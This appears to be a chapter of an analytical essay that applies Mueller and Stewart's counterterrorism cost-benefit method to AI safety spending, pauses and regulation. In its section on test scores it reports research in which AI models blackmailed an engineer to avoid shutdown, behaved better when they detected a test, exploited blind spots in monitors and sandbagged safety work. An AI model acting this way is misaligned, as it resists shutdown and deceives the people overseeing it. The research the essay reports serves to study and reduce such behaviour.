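Defenders of the spending credited the new security measures for the small number of deaths after 9/11. The journalist Peter Bergen suggested that "defensive measures are working." By 2009, former Vice President Dick Cheney was claiming that they had saved "perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives." If he was right, the spending passed the test, because even 100,000 lives over eight years would be 12,500 a year, slightly more than the 11,797 a year that Mueller and Stewart calculated it would have to save.

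Mueller and Stewart's review of 124 plots points to a much smaller number. If the 97 foiled plots would have raised the death toll from six a year to 12 or 18, the police prevented between half and two-thirds of the deaths. That is a large proportional reduction in a small loss. Even at $15 million per life, the doubled value for deaths from terrorism, the higher estimate of 12 lives saved a year is worth $180 million, about a four-hundredth of the new spending.

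This estimate is a judgment about how competent the plotters were, and a single exception could make it too low. If one foiled plot would otherwise have brought down an airliner with 200 people aboard, it would have killed about as many people as the higher estimate allows for all 97 plots. The estimate could also be too high, because stopping a plot that depended on an FBI infiltrator may not have prevented anything. Mueller and Stewart found the schemes especially incoherent when no infiltrator was helping.

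Officials also said they had foiled plots that they couldn't disclose. Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who followed plots from inside the intelligence community, had not seen any significant one that the government disrupted and kept secret. His account is better evidence against the officials' claim than their failure to give examples to the *Washington Post*, because he had the clearances to know. He also thought the government went out of its way to take credit for "non-plots" such as its own sting operations.

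The amount of police work is a poor guide to how much it reduces risk. Mueller and Stewart's *Chasing Ghosts* reports that the government follows up more than 5,000 tips a day and estimates that it has pursued well over 10 million since 2001. The 62 cases of Islamist terrorism the book lists involved only about 100 real or would-be terrorists. Likewise, the number of papers that AI safety researchers publish measures their effort, not how much they reduce risk.

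### Deterrence and displacement

Security can also deter people before they start planning, which leaves even less evidence than a foiled plot. Mueller and Stewart accept that deterrence has protected particular targets. Many would-be terrorists in the United States were angry about American military policy, but few considered attacking military bases, which are well guarded, and some chose recruiting centers in shopping malls instead. Because a determined attacker can nearly always find another target, Mueller and Stewart doubt that deterrence explains why there was so little terrorism.

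Other researchers take deterrence more seriously. Robert Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* argues that governments can deter many terrorists and their supporters. The George W. Bush administration, in office when it was written, disagreed, as did an earlier RAND study, which called the idea "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism. Wasson and Bluesteen's *Cognitive Defense* (2017) argues that it is virtually impossible to dissuade many modern adversaries from ever attacking, as the United States dissuaded the Soviet Union, but that defenders may be able to influence which targets the less sophisticated ones choose.

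A security system may deter attacks or merely displace them. *Understanding the role of deterrence in counterterrorism security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009) offers a framework for telling these apart. RAND's summary of the paper describes deterrence as a major factor in the cost-effectiveness of many programs, yet "not well understood or measured." In *The positive force of deterrence*, Kessel (2010) similarly argued that deterrence may matter more than stopping attacks but that nobody had quantified it.

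Suppose that barriers at one mall deter 60 percent of the attackers who would have struck it. If two-thirds of those people attack an equally vulnerable mall instead, the first mall's risk falls by 60 percent, but the country avoids only 20 percent of the attacks that mall would have suffered.

Attackers can also adapt without changing targets. Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, list several ways, including hiding from a defense, attacking it directly and tolerating its effects. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, warned against treating the threat as static. A measure that halves the risk in its first year may therefore reduce it much less by its fifth.

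Deterrence can still be useful when it only displaces an attack. The 9/11 attacks cost about 400 times as much as the Boston bombing, so airport security that leads a terrorist to bomb a street instead of an airliner can remove nearly all of the loss without preventing the attack. Mueller and Stewart pay little attention to this when they argue that attackers can find other targets.

### What a better test score shows

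An AI safety measure might improve a model's score on a safety test, reduce incidents when people use the model, or lower the probability of a catastrophe. A proportionality test for extinction requires an estimate of how much the measure changes the probability of catastrophe, but most of the available evidence is about test scores.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put models from across the industry into fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to train Anthropic's Claude models out of such behavior. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 percent of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test.

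How a model was trained is better evidence of how much the training reduces risk than its test score is. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test but not in separate audits. They got better results by training models on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. In the test the model itself faces the dilemma, so a model trained on these conversations couldn't pass just by memorizing what to do in that situation.

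A drop in Claude's blackmail rate from 96 percent to zero on this test does not mean that the risk fell by 100 percent. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce vivid results to describe to policymakers. The researchers invented an extreme situation, and the 96 percent was not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail people in an ordinary office.

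Models can also detect when they are being tested. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0 percent for misaligned behavior, but the score rose to 8 percent when the team subtracted a pattern linked to test awareness from its internal activity. If a model behaves well partly because it detects the test, its test results overstate how well it will behave elsewhere.

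Training may change a model's behavior only in situations like the ones it covered, so an analyst shouldn't assume that an improvement carries over to ordinary use until someone has checked.

### From test scores to incidents and catastrophes

A perfect score also leaves room for rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.3 percent of the time. Its chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without a single failure is:

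(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

Passing 1,000 tests without a failure can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 0.3 percent, which would mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

Companies could learn more by measuring serious incidents per million tasks in ordinary use, for models with and without the new training, doing the same kind of work. A perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't provide these rates, and the public incident databases don't record how many tasks went well. A simple comparison of old and new models would also mislead, because new models differ in many other ways and people give them harder jobs.

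Companies also have to notice the failures. Anthropic's 2026 research includes SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of transcripts that exploit blind spots in the systems that monitor advanced AI. Fewer reported incidents could mean that the models behave better or that the monitors miss more failures.

No AI catastrophes have happened, so there are none to count. A drop in everyday incidents would be weak evidence that a safety measure prevents catastrophes, because training may remove the harmless failures and leave the dangerous ones. Some people similarly worried that the police catch only the incompetent terrorists while the smart ones wait for an opportunity. Mueller and Stewart replied that the smart ones should have done something after more than a decade. This reply is less convincing for AI because a model able to defeat human control may not exist yet, so the absence of disasters doesn't show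 that today's training would restrain one.

Researchers can still study steps on the way to a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic's list includes a method for testing whether training can stop a scheming AI from deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Experiments like this could show how much a safety measure reduces the risk at one step, but someone would still have to judge how much that step contributes to the overall risk.

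### Models with an unknown productivity

Economists who calculate how much to spend on AI safety need to know how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones, for instance, has to assume how effective it is. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined this unknown in two 2026 papers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the monthly chance of a catastrophe.

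Gan's other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same basic model. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces the danger from every later model:

Monthly hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−*S*)

At the usual level of effort, *S* grows by about 0.086 a month, so each month of work reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

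Gan derived this figure from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group had imagined AI going from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people would lose control of it. It thought that outside risk assessments and a government cap on risk could lower this chance to about 40 percent. Gan treated that policy as a 12-month pause at the start and solved for the rate of learning that would produce the same reduction. Going from 75 to 40 percent reduces the risk by 47 percent. This reduction is an assumption, as is the similar one Mueller and Stewart used for homeland security.

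The model also has diminishing returns. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Raising that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 100 percent makes learning 2.7 times as fast as at 5 percent.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates what would happen if a company moved computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, giving up about two months of customer services. The table adds the risk reduction that each result implies.

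| Chance of catastrophe without the measure | Chance with the measure | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 32% |
| 25% | 14% | 45% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 48% |

The measure removes nearly half of the total hazard in every row. It reduces the overall probability of disaster by a smaller percentage when the hazard is very high, because a world that avoids one disaster is then likely to suffer another. An analyst therefore can't apply a risk-reduction percentage from a low-risk case to a high-risk one.

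A regulator would have to choose a rule without knowing how productive safety research is. The paper tries 13 versions of how the research might work and looks for the fixed rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known how productive the research was. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the regret was at most 0.28 percentage points.

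A rule can have a small regret even when catastrophe is likely. If the danger continues after AI has outperformed the top experts, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Its regret is small because the other rules in the comparison would do hardly any better.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is closer to a break-even analysis. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a government to limit both the monthly danger and the delay to AI development. In the main scenario the calculation has four steps:

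1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so *S* has to reach ln(57), or about 4.05.
2. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, *S* grows by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The government allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and a delay of 12.
4. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is about 0.57, no rule can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed.

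Gan also describes a policy that would keep both promises at 69 percent. The company does only safety research for a year, then uses its much larger supply of chips to repeat the original schedule while continuing the safety work. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. But if safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumed, learning enough would take more than 14 years.

Dario Amodei has argued that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. Gan finds this encouraging but points out that it doesn't give regulators a figure. The 57 percent threshold has a similar limitation, because it is a fraction of a figure from the AI Futures Project's opinions.

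### Measures that could raise the risk

A safety measure can also increase risk. Slow airport security may have caused hundreds of extra road deaths a year by leading some travelers to drive instead of fly. In Gan's model, a pause in AI development can increase the danger if researchers learn nothing from it. The danger comes from training a stronger AI model, which a pause only postpones, and from running existing models, which a pause prolongs by months.

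The timing of a pause makes a large difference. Gan doesn't report the next two results, but they follow from the paper's figures. A 12-month pause at the start, during which researchers learned nothing, would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 76 percent, because the early models are fairly safe. Near the end of the 18 months, running the strongest model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause with that model still in use would by itself carry about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

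A rule can also let a less careful developer take the lead, much as barriers at one mall can divert attackers to another. The AI Futures Project estimated that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan therefore limits the delay to 12 months but leaves the rival out of the model.

Suppose a careful company has an 80 percent chance of building the most advanced AI, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Otherwise a careless company builds it, and the risk is 20 percent. The overall risk is 12 percent. A new law then halves the careful company's risk to 5 percent but slows it down, so its chance of staying ahead falls to 50 percent. The overall risk rises to 12.5 percent, even though anyone who looked only at the careful company would conclude that the law halved the risk. With these invented numbers, the law reduces the overall risk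 only if the careful company's chance of staying ahead remains above about 53 percent.

This objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A testing requirement that takes a few days is unlikely to erase a company's lead of several months, but a year-long pause could. A rule that applies to every serious competitor avoids most of the problem, if governments can enforce it.

Safety research can have a similar side effect when it also makes models more capable, because dangerous abilities then arrive sooner. In the main case of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the regulator's worst regret is 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety work advances capabilities would reduce that regret to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged. Researchers can start investigating the first question now by checking whether a safety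 method also raises a model's scores on ordinary tests of ability.

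## What AI safety measures cost, including delay

The last term in Mueller and Stewart's formula is cost, which is harder to measure than it looks because budgets record only part of it. More than a third of the cost to Americans of extra domestic security in the decade after 9/11 never appeared in a security budget. The share missing from budgets is probably larger for AI, since the most expensive safety measures mainly take up time.

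### A trillion dollars in ten years

Mueller and Stewart added up how much more Americans spent or lost on domestic security than they would have at the level of 2001.

| Added cost, in 2010 dollars | In 2009 | 2001 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal homeland security | $50 billion | $360 billion |
| Federal intelligence | $15 billion | $110 billion |
| State and local governments | $10 billion | $110 billion |
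| Private companies | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| Terrorism insurance premiums | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| Passengers' time lost to airport screening | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Road deaths among people avoiding airport delays | $3 billion | $32 billion |
| Deadweight losses and lost consumer welfare | $30 billion | $245 billion |
| Total | $132 billion | $1,107 billion |

The first four rows are direct spending, which came to $690 billion over the decade. The other four, which Mueller and Stewart call opportunity costs, came to $417 billion. The last row is the largest opportunity cost and the hardest to check. Most of it is deadweight loss, the value of work, trade and investment lost because a tax or an added expense discourages them.

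Mueller and Stewart tested only the $75 billion in government spending for 2009. Testing the full $132 billion would have raised the break-even number from 1,667 small attacks a year to about 2,900.

Even the trillion-dollar total leaves out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also leaves out some 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003, as many people who feared flying or disliked the new screening drove instead. And it doesn't count the crimes that police and the FBI might have prevented if they had been less preoccupied with terrorism.

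The $417 billion doesn't include the value of other things the $690 billion could have bought, such as vaccines or smoke alarms. An analyst needs the figures in the table to judge whether a measure is worth its cost, but also needs to know what the alternatives would achieve to judge whether it is the best use of the money.

Mueller and Stewart conclude that avoiding overreaction is by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. Restraint costs almost nothing, and they estimate that an attack that provoked another war like the one in Iraq would cost about as much as a nuclear bomb at Grand Central.

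They also think politicians overestimate how much voters will punish restraint. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan made a few speeches, eventually withdrew the troops and won reelection. Britain seems to face a greater threat from terrorism at home than the United States does, yet it spends less than half as much on homeland security relative to its size.

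This advice also applies to AI failures that humanity survives. A government that banned new models for ten years after one embarrassing incident could easily do more harm than the incident did, so it would help to decide in advance how strong a response each kind of failure deserves.

### Current spending on AI safety

Nobody keeps a comparable account of spending on AI safety, but some budgets are public. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research, has had about £66 million a year (somewhat under $90 million). By comparison, Stanford's AI Index put corporate investment in AI worldwide at $252 billion in 2024.

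Together, these two safety budgets equal about 0.05% of that investment. The $75 billion that Mueller and Stewart tested was nearly 600 times the two budgets combined. Including other funders would raise the safety total, but it would still be far below homeland security spending.

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and their promises usually concern computing power instead of money. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible for this research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* mentions this pledge and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The paper's calculations start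 by assuming that a company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety.

Any total also depends on what counts as a safety measure. Training that makes a chatbot less likely to deceive people also makes it a better product, so a company might have paid for it anyway.

### The cost of complying with AI laws

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The state Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported the expected costs to the state government. The Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

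The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated those figures in its analysis of the final bill, although legislators had changed the bill in the meantime. They had removed a requirement for independent audits, and companies would now report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general.

Neither analysis estimates what companies would pay. The bill's supporters told legislators that its demands on large developers were minimal compared with what the companies already did voluntarily. If they are right, the law costs companies very little, but it also reduces risk very little unless it stops them from abandoning their precautions when competition gets harder. An analyst who assumes a low cost because companies already comply therefore can't credit the law with all the benefits of their precautions.

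The main estimate of the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The upper figure is about 0.1% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the state laws treat a developer as large.

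Rinehart's wide range reflects the estimate's uncertainty. The estimate is also for the 2025 version of the bill, which was stricter than the one New York adopted because it required regular outside audits. But staff hours don't include every expense. The amended act makes large developers pay assessments to cover the state's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service.

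Adding up a separate cost estimate for each state would count much of the same work more than once. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and requirements of the California and New York laws, so a developer that has prepared for one has done most of the work for the others. The main addition is an independent annual audit, starting in 2028. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says the developer must give the auditor all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what it has published. A hypothetical audit that occupied five specialists for a year at $400,000 each would cost $2 million, several times Rinehart's upper estimate for complying with the New York bill.

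The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act estimated that compliance would cost businesses €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had misinterpreted those figures. Neither estimate covers the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later and which are the part of the act most relevant to a catastrophe.

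A law's cost depends far more on how many businesses it covers than on how long its text is. Rinehart (2025) wrote in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that American AI rules could cost billions of dollars, but that figure included changes to a California privacy law that applies to many ordinary businesses. Laws aimed at a few of the largest developers can't cost that much through paperwork alone.

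A more demanding system would cost governments more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing some frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties would generally cover. The office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment plans in response. Such changes could matter much more than the commission's budget.

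### The cost of waiting for a model

OpenAI delayed its own work several times in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, a pause it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

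OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Most of the cost to society of such a pause comes from using better models later, rather than from idle chips and staff. Customers still had the previous model, so they lost only the difference in value between it and GPT-6.1 Astra until the replacement arrived. If that difference were worth a hypothetical $500 million a month, a one-month wait would cost them $500 million. If every later model also arrived a month late, they would lose a month of each improvement.

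A company can also reduce risk without stopping, by moving computing power into safety research. It has to take that power from customers, who lose services now, or from research on stronger models, which then arrive later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares these two options for a company that uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on stronger models, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety.

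Whether it is cheaper to take computing power from customers or to slow the research depends on what happens to the research chips once the company has finished its strongest model. If those chips can immediately serve customers, finishing the model raises the customers' share of computing power from 45 to 95 percent. Delay is then costly, and taking computing power from customers is cheaper. If the chips can't be switched, the customers' share stays at 45 percent, delay costs much less, and slowing the research is cheaper. In the paper's main case, taking computing power from customers becomes the cheaper option when their share after the model is finished exceeds 63.5 percent.

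One leading company's 2026 accounts complicate this, because at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. When research uses that large a share, diverting a little of it hardly slows progress, so slowing research is the cheaper choice even if customers could use all the chips afterward.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

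The largest possible cost of delay is going without the benefits of a technology that transforms the economy. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for much faster growth.

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, based on $10 million per statistical life and 40 remaining years. That is six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes annually. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Growth is ten times the risk, so in this model people should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

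If the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, how long people should run it depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start, with either value of γ.

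In Jones's second model, which is closer to the usual debate, society chooses once whether to adopt AI, and all the extinction risk comes at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the results when γ is 2. The risks in the last column are Jones's figures, and the welfare scores follow from his formula.

| Future | Welfare score | Largest extinction risk worth taking |
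|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | Not applicable |
| AI raises growth to 10% a year | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI makes consumption infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | 458 | 29.0% |
| AI makes consumption infinite and halves the death rate | 467 | 30.4% |

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the score with AI exceeds 325. Faster growth raises the score only to 342, so the chance of survival must be above 95.1 percent, which makes the highest acceptable risk 4.9 percent. Even infinite wealth adds little, because well-being can't rise above the ceiling.

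Longer lives would justify accepting a much larger risk of extinction than more money would, because the gain and the loss are both in years of life and diminishing returns to money don't apply. In a society with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's life span would be worth up to a 50 percent chance of extinction, since half a chance of twice as much life gives the same expected years of life.

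Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, people who care more about the distant future should accept less risk. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer too.

Jones chose the numbers for illustration and didn't claim to settle whether to stop AI, but they help identify what people disagree about. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of about 5 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. That is right at the limit if AI brings only faster growth, and far below it if AI also halves the death rate. Someone who thinks AI is worth the risk therefore has to rely more on medical progress than on economic growth, unless the risk is well under 5 percent.

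### Benefits postponed or lost

In Jones's second model, the only options are to adopt AI immediately or never adopt it, so the model doesn't include a pause. If AI is still available after a pause, people still get most of its benefits, but later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further.

The same formula can be extended to calculate the welfare lost by waiting, which Jones didn't do. Suppose γ is 2, AI would raise growth to 10 percent and halve the death rate, and the economy grows at 2 percent during the wait. A one-year delay lowers the welfare score from 458 to 455, a loss of 0.6 percent. Giving up AI altogether lowers it to 325, a loss of 29 percent. If adopting AI now carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, a one-year delay must reduce that risk to about 9.5 percent to break even, and a ten-year delay must cut it roughly in half.

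Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, similarly extended Jones's first model. He assumed that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly risk, and that a six-month pause would lower that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause reduced welfare in most cases, by up to about 0.4 percent, but increased it by 3.27 percent in the most favorable case. Houlden also found that ordinary growth makes people less willing to run a dangerous AI, because they would get richer without it. In one case, ordinary growth shortened the AI's optimal running time from 37 years to 15.

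Houlden also looked for the best length for a pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in that part of the code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

People who die during a pause in AI development don't get the benefits that come later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped popularize concern about extinction from AI, treats this as the main harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because aging and disease already kill about 170,000 people a day.

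In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − chance of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent limit looks much less reasonable when the deaths are certain rather than possible. By the same arithmetic, people should approve a treatment that would immediately kill 97 percent of them and let the other 3 percent live 1,400 years.

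Bostrom then allows safety research to lower the risk over time. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short when research progresses quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Longer delays make sense when the initial risk is high and progress is moderately slow. In many cases he favors developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

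In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work and notes that, in a 2003 paper, he found it could justify even very long delays. Haggstrom adds that most people would not accept a high risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

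Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, wants a much longer delay, with superintelligence postponed until 2040. The most favorable assumption for early deployment is that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately end all deaths. On that assumption, at 170,000 deaths a day, the ten-year delay would result in about 620 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 8 percentage points to save as many lives.

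Someone could easily believe that ten years of work would lower the risk by that much if they thought the chance of losing control of AI was 75 percent, as in the scenario on which Gan based his model. But the superforecasters' median estimate is 0.38 percent, and anyone who agrees with it can't believe this, because there isn't that much risk to remove.

By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's 11-day pause would cause nearly 2 million deaths, but only if it delayed superintelligence by the full 11 days. OpenAI's competitors kept working, and the company may have made up some of the time. A pause at one company probably delays the field by much less than the length of the pause, so both the harm from delay and the effect on overall risk are smaller than they look.

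During a pause, the models already running pose less danger as researchers learn. At the usual rate of learning in Gan's model, a 12-month pause adds about as much danger as seven and a half months would if the danger stayed at its starting level.

### Rivals and concentrated power

Some costs of delay, such as ground lost to rivals, have no natural price in dollars. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies Gan's approach to agreements between countries, models a rival that starts six months behind and closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses alone, the rival overtakes it after about 12 months. The model's settings were chosen to make catching up take 12 months, so this result isn't independent evidence that a country could pause for a year before being overtaken.

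Reporting the lost lead in months is probably more informative than converting it to dollars, because the harm from losing it depends on how much more dangerous the rival is.

Paperwork requirements can also burden some developers more than their rivals. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) points out that New York has no practical way to enforce the act against a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States, even if New Yorkers use its models. The law firm asks whether this puts American developers at a disadvantage. Compliance takes a few thousand hours of work a year, so the disadvantage is very small, but the same concern would be a serious objection to a licensing system that delayed American models by six months.

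An agreement that covers the main rivals needs a way to check compliance, which also costs money. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China in which the initial monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars. That is a lot compared with today's safety budgets but very little compared with the benefits a long slowdown might postpone.

Safety measures can also concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford a license, they face less competition, and a government that decides who may train advanced models gains a great deal of control over the economy. But an unrestricted race could also leave one company or country in charge. The AI Futures Project's proposal would slow development and spread power across more companies and countries. An analyst should therefore compare how power would be distributed under a safety measure and under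 an unrestricted race.

### Benefits besides preventing a catastrophe

A proportionality test that counts all these costs should also count every benefit. Rinehart argues that aligning a model is more useful for preventing accidental harms, such as bad advice and factual errors, than for stopping people who want to build weapons. Rinehart means this as a criticism of the RAISE Act, which is concerned with extreme harms, but preventing ordinary mistakes is also a benefit. If better training saved each of 100 million users $1 a year, it would be worth $100 million a year even if it did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

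Not all of that can be credited to a law, because customers prefer reliable products and companies would fix many of these failures without a legal requirement. A law contributes most when the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers, such as fraud victims, because the developer has less reason to spend money protecting them.

Reporting rules also produce information. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of serious AI incidents every year, starting in 2027. Insurers and regulators currently have little information beyond news reports. With better records, they could find that some expensive precautions are unnecessary or that cheap ones are missing, and either finding could save much more than the $2 million a year California expected to spend on enforcement.

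## Full calculations for AI safety spending

A few economists and philosophers have combined probability, loss, risk reduction and cost to estimate how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. They conclude that governments spend far too little, whereas Mueller and Stewart used similar arithmetic to argue that American governments spent far too much on counterterrorism. The results differ partly because an AI catastrophe would do much more harm than terrorism and partly because the AI calculations depend on numbers nobody has measured.

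### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

In "The A.I. Dilemma", Jones asks whether people should adopt a dangerous AI. In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes they will adopt it and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer.

One typical person stands for the whole population. Each year for ten years, this person divides an income between consumption and mitigation, which is Jones's word for anything that lowers the risk. At the end of the decade, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the survivors never face the danger again. More mitigation therefore means a poorer decade but a better chance of living beyond it. The best amount is the one at which another dollar of mitigation would add exactly as much expected well-being later as it takes away now. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula:

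Share of income spent on mitigation ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when mitigation spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million becomes about 180 years at the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which Jones considers low, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

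That is only a first estimate, because effectiveness and the remaining risk both change as spending rises. Jones therefore adds a curve that relates the two. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Half of it will remain however much people spend, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest:

Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's lowers it to 0.625 percent. The baseline also accounts for a 40-year-old having fewer years left to lose when the danger arrives, which reduces the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

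With these numbers, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
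| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
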